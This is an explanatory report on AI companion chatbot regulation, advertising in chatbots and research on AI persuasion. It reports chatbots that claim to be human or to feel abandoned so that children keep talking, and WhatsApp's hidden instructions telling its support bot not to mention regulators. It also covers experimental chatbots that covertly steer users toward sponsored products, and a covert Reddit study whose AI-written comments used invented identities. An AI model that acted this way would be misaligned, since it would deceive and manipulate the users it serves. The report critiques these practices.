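- For everyone, a break reminder every two hours, a summary of time spent, and an exit with no manipulative obstacles.
- By default, a version of the chatbot with limited sycophancy, no pretence of human emotion and no romance. Users could create an account to turn such features on.
- For minors with accounts, no intimate features unless a parent allows them.
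- Exemptions for chatbots that have proved safe in a risk assessment, or that can't sustain long conversations or remember earlier ones, instead of for whole categories such as customer service.

JCOTS admits that little evidence connects any particular feature to harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway because some users have suffered severely, and because years of research have still not settled the effects of social media. It also wants a review after one year. This is a good way to legislate under uncertainty if somebody can collect and check the data, but Virginia has no technical agency to do so.

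Companion chatbots may need stricter rules than general assistants, even though most people seek comfort elsewhere. JCOTS cites tests in which researchers simulated teenagers' mental health emergencies. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots.

Design is also hard to separate from content in a chatbot. An exit button is clearly design, but a chatbot expresses affection or flattery in words. A default version that avoids saying "I" and never imitates empathy would change the content of almost every reply. The distinction works best if "content" means topics and opinions, so that a chatbot could discuss heartbreak but not pretend that the user had broken its heart.

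### Does disclosure protect people?

Most of these laws assume that users are safer if they know they are talking to a machine. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked characters on several services whether they were human. In *The Ticker Tape*, she quotes the answers from her screenshots.

Several chatbots claimed to be human when asked. One Character.AI character answered, "Yes, I am", and then mentioned travelling through time. Another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human, I assure you". On the companion app Nastia, one chatbot said it wasn't quite human, but another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi chatbot said it was definitely human, and one on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human. The chatbot Pi said it was an AI.

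This informal test covered only a handful of characters, so it can't show how common such claims are. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because a label elsewhere on the screen might satisfy SB 243 whatever the character says. Few adults would believe they were talking to Oscar Wilde, and some would be annoyed if the chatbot stepped out of character. The Nastia reply is much harder to excuse as fiction, because the person asked a direct question and got a realistic, false answer. Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent such answers to children, but not to adults.

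Disclosure is useful when people can't tell whether they are talking to a human or an AI. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found dark patterns in all of them. One app, Linky, resembled a human dating service, and the user received unsolicited messages from apparent humans. A clear label on each message would tell the user whether a human had sent it.

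For most users of companion apps, though, a label adds little, because people can respond emotionally to something they know is a machine, as Luria and Turkle observed. A label also does not remove other features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, such as Linky's slot-machine games or the HiWaifu pop-up that suggests similar characters whenever someone closes a chat.

Disclosure may still help children who take a character's claims literally. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general described parents' reports of chatbots that tried to keep children talking by claiming to be human and to feel abandoned. But disclosure would not be enough if the chatbot kept saying it felt abandoned, so the company would also have to stop that false claim.

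### Regulators, and the sale of private chats

Regulators have also used older powers to examine companion makers. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered several companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they assess their chatbots' safety as companions, limit harm to children and make money from engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders could yield internal records that outside researchers can't get.

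In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages. It did not rule on whether Replika manipulated people. Data law is easier to apply than a rule against manipulation, because a regulator can establish that an age check is missing without measuring anyone's emotions.

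Character.AI's bankruptcy raised a different problem with data. When the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, it held a huge collection of intimate conversations, some of them with children. Phillips warned that a buyer could reuse or license them. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of the chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

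In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the service will continue and that adults' data will move with it, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. Excluding minors' data meets the most urgent objection, though the buyer will still hold what adults confided to Character.ai. Adam's Law would not have helped those adults, because its ban on selling personal information covers only children and starts in July 2027.

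### Objections over speech, age checks and access

In the United States, companies may argue that restrictions on chatbots violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. JCOTS describes an unsettled debate about whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Even if it isn't, users may have a right to receive it. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could consider the question. Rules about exit buttons and time limits are probably easier to defend than rules about what a character may say. The ban on simulated romance with children does restrict what a character may say, but its defenders can point out that American law already gives children special protection from sexual material.

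Age checks raise a separate privacy concern because a company may have to collect more data about all its users to protect some of them. Eichen and Leong explain that, under a related California law, phones will send apps only an age bracket. Where no such signal is available, such as in a web browser, proposed state regulations would allow face scans, official identification, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The cryptographic methods best address the privacy concern, but the regulations would not require companies to use them.

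Companies can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child protections, but this would limit adults' choices. Unless a company actually knew that a user was an adult, it could not lift the two-hour daily limit or switch on the chatbot's memory. Someone who is housebound and talks to a companion every evening might reasonably object to either restriction. Virginia's proposal leaves adults more choice, since they could turn intimate features back on. It would also offer safer defaults to the many adults who have come to harm and whom a law for children does not protect.

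Some lonely people may lose help they value, though it is unclear how long the help lasts. In one trial of specialised mental health chatbots, depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit nearly disappeared after three. A survey by RAND and Harvard researchers found that about 13% of American youth, or 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice.

Supporters of Adam's Law can reply that it does not cut these users off. Children can still talk to the chatbot for two hours a day, and it can tell them where to find help with abuse, neglect or bullying. The law will work less well for a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile. Only a parent with a linked account can change the default settings, so a 17-year-old without one can't switch on the chatbot's memory or extend a conversation beyond an hour. Because some parents are dangerous, the act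 excuses a company from sending a crisis alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but it has no similar exception for the time limits.

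## Advertising inside chatbots

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in the United States. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026).

A chatbot operator that sells advertising has to please advertisers as well as users. Someone who asks about mattresses wants good advice, and a mattress company wants a sale. Often the same answer serves both. When it doesn't, it matters a lot whether the company can buy a recommendation inside the answer, which changes the advice, or only a labelled ad below it, which doesn't. An operator can also secretly instruct its chatbot to protect the operator's own interests, with no advertiser involved.

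### How ads in ChatGPT work

So far, OpenAI sells ads in a labelled box. According to its user guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, these may appear on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI does not show ads on more expensive plans or to users it knows or predicts are under 18.

The system picks an ad using the current conversation and details such as the user's general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and the ads that person has clicked or hidden. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version in August that used the current topic, rough location and type of device until the user opted in to more. Advertisers write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. They receive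 total views and clicks but never see the chats.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo promised that ads would not influence answers, that the company would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that users would always have some way to avoid ads.

The promise that ads won't influence answers is partly supported by how the product is built. The ads run on separate systems, and the chat model can't see an ad unless the user chooses to share it. Outsiders can't inspect those systems, but they could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often advertisers' products come up. A difference would be strong evidence against the promise, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, since a model could favour advertisers on every account.

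OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. This should rule out the case that worried Susser and colleagues, in which a system shows people a psychiatrist's advertisement when they feel worst. But the boundary will be hard to draw. WeightWatchers is one of the advertisers, and a request for low-calorie dinners could come from a keen cook or from someone with an eating disorder.

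People on ChatGPT's free plan can turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. Turning ads off takes five steps in the settings. When someone who has done so reaches the message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner with a button that turns ads back on. Design researchers would recognise this imbalance in effort, although OpenAI explains the trade-off and lets people reverse their choice. Go subscribers pay for ChatGPT but still see ads unless they move down to the free plan and turn them off there, or move up to a more expensive plan.

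### What changed between February and October

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Where OpenAI sells ads** | United States | More than 40 countries by the end of August |
| **Where ads appear** | Below an answer | Below an answer and, in a test, on screen while ChatGPT generates an image |
| **Which ad comes first** | The one most relevant to the chat | A combination of factors, including relevance and advertisers' bids |
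| **How businesses buy** | Through OpenAI's sales team, agencies and partners | Also through a self-service website |

The most important change is in how ads are ranked. At launch, OpenAI told users in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers fitted a conversation, the most relevant would come first. Its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, now describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the standard version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

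Suppose one mattress company bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8. The weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the more relevant company wins and pays about $2.50 a click. But if the first company raises its bid above $6, it wins despite being half as relevant. Relevance still counts for a lot, and users are probably better off than if money alone decided, but they are no longer getting what the February announcement described.

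Advertisers can also set the system to aim for purchases and other results. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that campaigns paying by the click or optimised for outcomes now made up the majority. An ad system with that goal learns when people are likely to buy, whether or not buying is good for them. On Klenk's indifference account, even an honest, labelled ad could therefore count as manipulation, as could much advertising elsewhere.

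By 31 August, OpenAI was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 for a year's subscription to Go. The average is rough because it includes subscribers who see no ads and users in countries where ads had barely started, but it suggests that OpenAI has a lot of room to show more ads or more lucrative ones.

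OpenAI is testing several ad formats in ChatGPT. One shows a few pictures from a single advertiser while the user waits for an image to generate, then removes them when the image is ready. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a sponsored box shared by several companies, which might help people compare them. OpenAI also wants businesses to interact with users in "more native ways". The Next Web (2026) reported that the advertising firm Smartly was helping to build ads that hold a conversation, and warned that these could make it harder to tell advertising from the chat people had come for. Users may easily forget a label at the top of such a conversation ten messages later.

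Advertisers are divided about whether the ads work. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor performance days before OpenAI announced the milestone. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) presents OpenAI's case that they do, including a measurement firm's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer credited to ChatGPT ads than to its paid search ads. Some of those customers might have joined anyway. Experiments that show ads in some regions and withhold them in others can account for this, and OpenAI says it is exploring them with three partners. One partner has reported a statistically significant rise in sales for Dose, a wellness brand. OpenAI chose these examples, which measure gains to advertisers but not whether customers were still happy with their purchases a month later.

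### When the recommendation is the advertisement

OpenAI says it does not sell recommendations inside answers. Researchers have built chatbots that include such recommendations, and the results support keeping advertising separate from answers.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies. The 179 participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred replies that contained hidden ones. When they wanted to change their ad settings, they tended to ask the chatbot and ignored the disclosure the researchers had provided.

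*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine promoted these books through their placement, while the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them.

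About 22% of people using search chose a sponsored book, compared with about 61% of those whom the chatbot tried to persuade. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen one if the promotion had no effect. Search placement therefore made little difference, while the chatbot got roughly half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book to choose a sponsored one, assuming nobody moved the other way.

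Most participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and fewer than 10% did when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. This suggests that a label alone is not enough, though it doesn't prove that labels are useless. Users can learn from a label that somebody paid, but not which better book the chatbot failed to mention.

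The stakes in the experiments were low, because the worst outcome was an unwanted book. People may be more careful with a mortgage, or they may rely on the chatbot more because mortgages are confusing. The experiments also have little relevance to ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below an answer that the advertiser did not write. They are much more relevant to conversational ads, in which the advertiser's chatbot talks to the user.

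### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

A company can bias a chatbot's advice without selling anything. Meta's WhatsApp has a support chatbot that helps users with their accounts. On 8 October 2026, Dan Saltman's company, Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, found instructions to an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. The instructions did not appear on screen. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Redact then read all 545 pages in the help centre.

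*WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes 102 hidden notes on 80 pages. Most were harmless, such as an explanation that refunds for a paid service go through the app store. But on the page about deleting an account, one note read, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another told the chatbot not to cite or interpret privacy laws when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action, even if the user raised those laws directly.

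WIRED reported the story on 19 October. Its journalists confirmed that the instructions appeared in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). By 18 October they were gone. WhatsApp told WIRED that it had written the notes for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the public pages. It said it wanted the chatbot to explain WhatsApp's features and not give legal advice.

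The bug explains how the public came to see the instructions, but not why WhatsApp wrote them. WhatsApp's point about legal advice is a fair defence of the second note, because a chatbot that misreads a privacy law could do real damage. It is a poor defence of the first, because telling a frustrated customer that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells people they can complain to one.

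Saltman gains from the publicity because he sells a product to people who want to erase their data, but WIRED confirmed that the text was real. What the chatbot told users is less certain, since models don't always follow instructions and few people may have asked. If it followed the rule, a European who couldn't delete an account might have concluded that nobody outside WhatsApp could help. That would be deliberate deception by omission, because somebody wrote the rule.

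An "ad" label would not help here because there was no ad. Publishing a chatbot's instructions would help journalists more than customers, who won't read them. Regulators could set a narrower rule that a support chatbot must name the relevant authority whenever a user asks where to complain. They could easily check compliance by asking the chatbot that question.

### Who should pay for free chatbots

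The best argument for advertising is that most people don't pay for ChatGPT. Proton, which sells privacy-focused software, says about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users pay, which leaves about 760 million using it for free. OpenAI says ads help keep the free plan fast and allow more generous usage limits. Without ads, a student who can't afford a subscription might get a much weaker tutor than a classmate who has one.

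This argument supports ads on the free plan better than ads on Go, whose users are already paying. Proton suggests that sceptics may see the ads on Go as a precedent that lets OpenAI reassure existing subscribers now and extend ads to other paid plans later. Proton competes for customers who worry about privacy, but the concern is reasonable because OpenAI has promised an ad-free paid plan, not that every paid plan now without ads will stay that way.

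Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has decided against ads altogether. Its post *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Users might then wonder about the motive behind every suggestion.

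That objection applies to ads that affect answers. Anthropic objects to separate, labelled ads because they reward the operator for keeping people in the app, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. The changes in ChatGPT's ad auction and ad formats fit this prediction, though OpenAI has kept ads out of the answers so far.

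Anthropic has commercial reasons for saying this. It earns money from businesses and subscribers, and it ran Super Bowl commercials that contrasted its policy with OpenAI's. Companies that sell subscriptions can still be tempted to maximise engagement, because people who use a product every day are more likely to renew. ChatGPT's flattering update came out more than nine months before its first ad. Anthropic admits that its choice has trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and it promises to explain its reasons if it changes the policy.

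According to *LLM Ads Explained*, a guide for marketers, Google runs ads in its AI search features and Microsoft runs them in Copilot, both using advertisers' existing campaigns, while the AI search company Perplexity has given up advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalise the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A conversation that contains no ads can therefore still help to sell things. Somebody who talks to Meta AI about hiking may see an ad for boots in another app the next day, without remembering the conversation that prompted it.

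Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the ads began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong, and she takes the access argument seriously. But people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda. She worries that ads built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect.

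She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles and later ones to break them. Facebook, she writes, also began with promises about users' control of their data, and dropped them gradually as its advertising business grew. Her evidence that OpenAI has already started down this path is thinner. It rests on reports that the company optimises for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. The comparison with Facebook is a good reason to want promises that OpenAI can't quietly revise, and Hitzig offers three ways to get them or to do without ads:

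- **Charge businesses more.** Companies that use AI to replace expensive labour would pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- **Give outsiders binding power.** A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations advertisers may benefit from and what the company must tell people.
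- **Move the data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their records, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health data.

The surcharge would remove the conflict of interest most completely, but a company that adopted it alone would lose business customers to cheaper rivals. The telephone fund works because the government makes every carrier contribute. A data cooperative would protect old conversations, but an ad system can still target users based on the current one, as ChatGPT's contextual ads do. The board seems the most practical of the three, if its powers cover the ranking of ads and the introduction of new formats as well as data.

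Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 with questions about advertising in chatbots. An obvious question to add now is why, after February, OpenAI changed its explanation of which ad comes first, and whether it told the people who had already agreed to see the ads about the change.

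## The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments in a debating forum on Reddit to test how well AI could change people's minds. Nobody in the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers argued that they could study the danger of AI persuasion realistically only if people didn't know about the experiment.

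The forum, r/changemyview, has about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and if a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". The deltas are a public record of when people say they changed their minds, which makes the forum attractive to anyone who studies persuasion.

### How the experiment worked

According to the team's anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software selected new posts that a model could answer without information about recent events, and assigned each one at random to one of three methods. In the generic method, AI models received only the post. In the personalised method, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on past comments that had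 earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, and another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say one of them read every comment beforehand to make sure it was not harmful.

Many of the comments included invented life stories. *META*, a post by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a personal experience. These claims were false because a program wrote the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to count the claims and checked a sample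 of its work.

Sources differ on the size of the experiment. The draft, written before the experiment ended, covers replies to 1,061 posts. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

According to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments, which the researchers took as a sign that bots could blend into online communities. But by the time the moderators listed the accounts, Reddit had removed all but 13 of them for breaking its terms of service, so its systems or staff had noticed something wrong.

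### Why the comparison with people is weak

| Who or what wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The draft concludes that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. However, the team randomly assigned posts only among the three AI methods, so the comparison with people was not randomized. The human figure comes from everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote just a quick sentence. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts, and the posts were chosen to suit the models.

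The draft partly answers this objection by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised method did better than 99% of them, and better than 98% of those who had already earned many deltas. The researchers also say the AI's advantage did not come from replying quickly. These comparisons are better, but they don't show how people and AI would do on the same posts.

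Deleted posts are a more serious problem. The team excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. People who stay to argue may be more likely both to keep their posts up and to award deltas, so excluding deleted posts could have raised the AI's success rate. It is unclear from the draft whether the human figure also excludes them. 404 Media reported the researchers' total of 137 deltas. Divided by 1,783 comments, that is about 8%, roughly half the average of the three AI rates in the table. It is still higher than the human 3%, though the human rate might also change if calculated the same way.

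The invented identities also make the result hard to interpret. A reader may reasonably give extra weight to an argument about sexual assault from a survivor. If a comment succeeded because it falsely claimed that experience, its success shows that lying works, which people already knew. The researchers could reply that a realistic test should include lies because real propagandists lie. That would be fair if the aim was to measure the threat from propagandists, but a test that includes lies doesn't show that AI argues better than people.

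Profiling people from their posting histories to personalise the arguments was the most intrusive part of the study, but it made almost no measurable difference. The personalised and generic methods had persuasion rates of 18% and 17%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Approval, discovery and reaction

A researcher then employed at the university presented the project to an ethics committee in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It was the only one of four proposed studies that used AI bots, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's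 rules.

The committee could advise on studies but not reject them, although the draft says that it "approved" this one. The researchers went against at least two of its three recommendations by telling participants nothing and knowingly breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators say that the team also switched from arguments based on values, which the committee had considered, to personalised ones without consulting it again.

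The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. This may be correct under employment law, but the project had gone through the university's ethics review, and the team cited that review when defending itself to the moderators.

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the rules but said the study was "crucial" because of the topic's importance. In a later comment, quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test AI's persuasive power realistically.

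The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that people did not come to the forum "to be experimented upon". They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise and advise against publication. The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before experiments. But it said the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members what had happened.

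Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the remaining accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. It also improved its tools for detecting similar activity, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Within days the researchers had decided not to publish and taken the draft offline. They also issued a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, which helps explain why its members stayed anonymous. Copies of the draft still circulate, and Reddit let the moderators release the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used. The results are therefore widely known, but the full study never appeared, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

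Outside experts were almost as critical as the moderators. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, criticized the experiment in The Atlantic, which used her words as its headline. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, objected to both the deliberate rule-breaking and the quality of the work. "Bad science is bad ethics," he told Swissinfo. If a study's evidence is weak, it has deceived people without anyone learning much from it.

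### Can useful knowledge justify deceiving people?

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to mislead participants. If people know that a study is about fake news, they will probably read more suspiciously than they do at home. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, argue that some research in their field would be impossible without deception. The usual conditions for deceiving participants are that the risk is minimal, that no more honest method would answer the question and that researchers explain it afterwards.

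But Murphy and Greene also say that people should know from the start that they are taking part in research and should agree to the use of their data. Their defense of misleading people about a study's purpose applies only to volunteers. The Reddit users in the Zurich study never volunteered, so the defense doesn't cover the experiment, regardless of the other conditions.

**Minimal risk.** Many of the comments were about subjects such as pit bulls or living with one's parents, and most of them probably hurt nobody. The researchers could catch an abusive comment by checking it, but they could not know who would read it. Someone who had been assaulted might have confided in an account that claimed the same experience. Nobody followed up with the people who received the comments, so the claim that the experiment did little harm is a guess. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The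 Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must know about risks even when they are low.

The experiment may also have harmed the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can work if they don't. One reader of the article replied that such trust was misplaced anyway. This is partly true, since anyone could have been running bots there. But members had a reason for their trust, because moderators enforced a rule against bots, and the researchers made that rule less reliable. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that ethics reviews usually focus on individual consent, so they can miss harm to a whole community.

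The researchers disclosed the experiment afterwards, which real propagandists would not do. They had planned to from the beginning and asked the moderators to let them inform the members. But a public announcement could miss someone who had posted in November and never returned, and it came too late for anyone to refuse to take part.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving its members. That avoids the ethical problem, but it can't show whether a real person would change their mind in a live discussion. Studies in which people consent to a real conversation are a better comparison, and several have hidden what the Zurich team said it had to hide.

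In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told participants the truth about their partner at the end. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) warned that it left out some details, and the researchers later revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive. Researchers can even present false claims to people who have consented. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), they warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected it before the participants left.

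The Zurich team objected in its draft that paid participants in studies of this kind know they are being observed and talk in an artificial setting, so they may not behave as they would in ordinary life. A later experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests that this limitation matters. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it quietly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. This changed opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did.

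So the Zurich researchers were right that persuasion in ordinary use can differ greatly from persuasion in a survey. But Velez and colleagues showed this with people who had consented. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, but they didn't know its topic or timing. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this much may have affected the results. Participants also knew they were using a chatbot, so we can't learn from the study how people respond to bots that pose as members of their community.

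Researchers could have come closer to answering that question without deceiving the whole forum. They could have asked members to agree that AI might write some of the replies to their posts over the next few months. Volunteers might have become more suspicious, but the team could have estimated that effect by checking whether they also gave fewer deltas to people. The moderators might have refused this too, though they say they have helped more than a dozen research teams. A refusal would have made the question harder to answer, but that risk is not a good reason to avoid asking for permission.

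Another defence of experiments without consent comes from business. A 2015 post in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* argues that testing a change on some people without their consent can be more ethical than imposing it on everyone untested. That makes sense when a company is about to change a product it controls. OpenAI, for example, was right to try its April 2025 update on a small group of users first, even though it misread the results. But the Zurich researchers had no authority over r/changemyview, and nobody was about to fill it with AI comments as a matter of policy, so the experiment did not spare its members anything worse.

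Academics can fairly complain of a double standard, because companies constantly experiment on their users and rarely face an ethics committee. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network of researchers, condemns the Zurich study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), but also says that companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. It wants regulators to support transparency about experiments on the public, whoever runs them. Many users seem to share that priority. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency most in social media experiments, and that fewer put the purpose of the research first.

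## Experiments on political persuasion and on correcting false beliefs

The secret experiment on Reddit could not show how strongly AI changes minds, because it had no fair comparison with people and many of its arguments relied on made-up personal histories. Experiments with volunteers give a clearer answer. Typically, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for about ten minutes and then rate it again. Researchers compare the final ratings with those of a control group. A shift of ten points might mean that average agreement was 50 in the chatbot group and 40 in the control group, which is not the same as one person in ten switching sides.

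### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with adults in the United Kingdom. The paper gives a total of 76,977 participants, but a summary of the version published in *Science* in December 2025 gives 42,357, presumably because many people took part more than once.

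The average shift was 9.4 points. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of a 2024 version, probably the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 points |
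| A second model that picked the most persuasive reply | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and at each turn it chose from at least 12 candidates. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot whatever safeguards the large companies adopt, although they would need a lot of recorded conversations. The selection process is also close to a pure case of what Klenk calls manipulation, because it picks replies for their effect on belief, whether or not they give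 the person a good reason.

Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in the *Science* study had only people's opinions, their reasons for them and some basic facts such as age and party. These experiments can't show what a chatbot could do with far more information, such as a companion chatbot that someone has told about their fears every night for a year.

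The two studies differ on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The second result deserves more weight because the study was larger.

### More facts, and more false ones

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide information, and less persuasive when told to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

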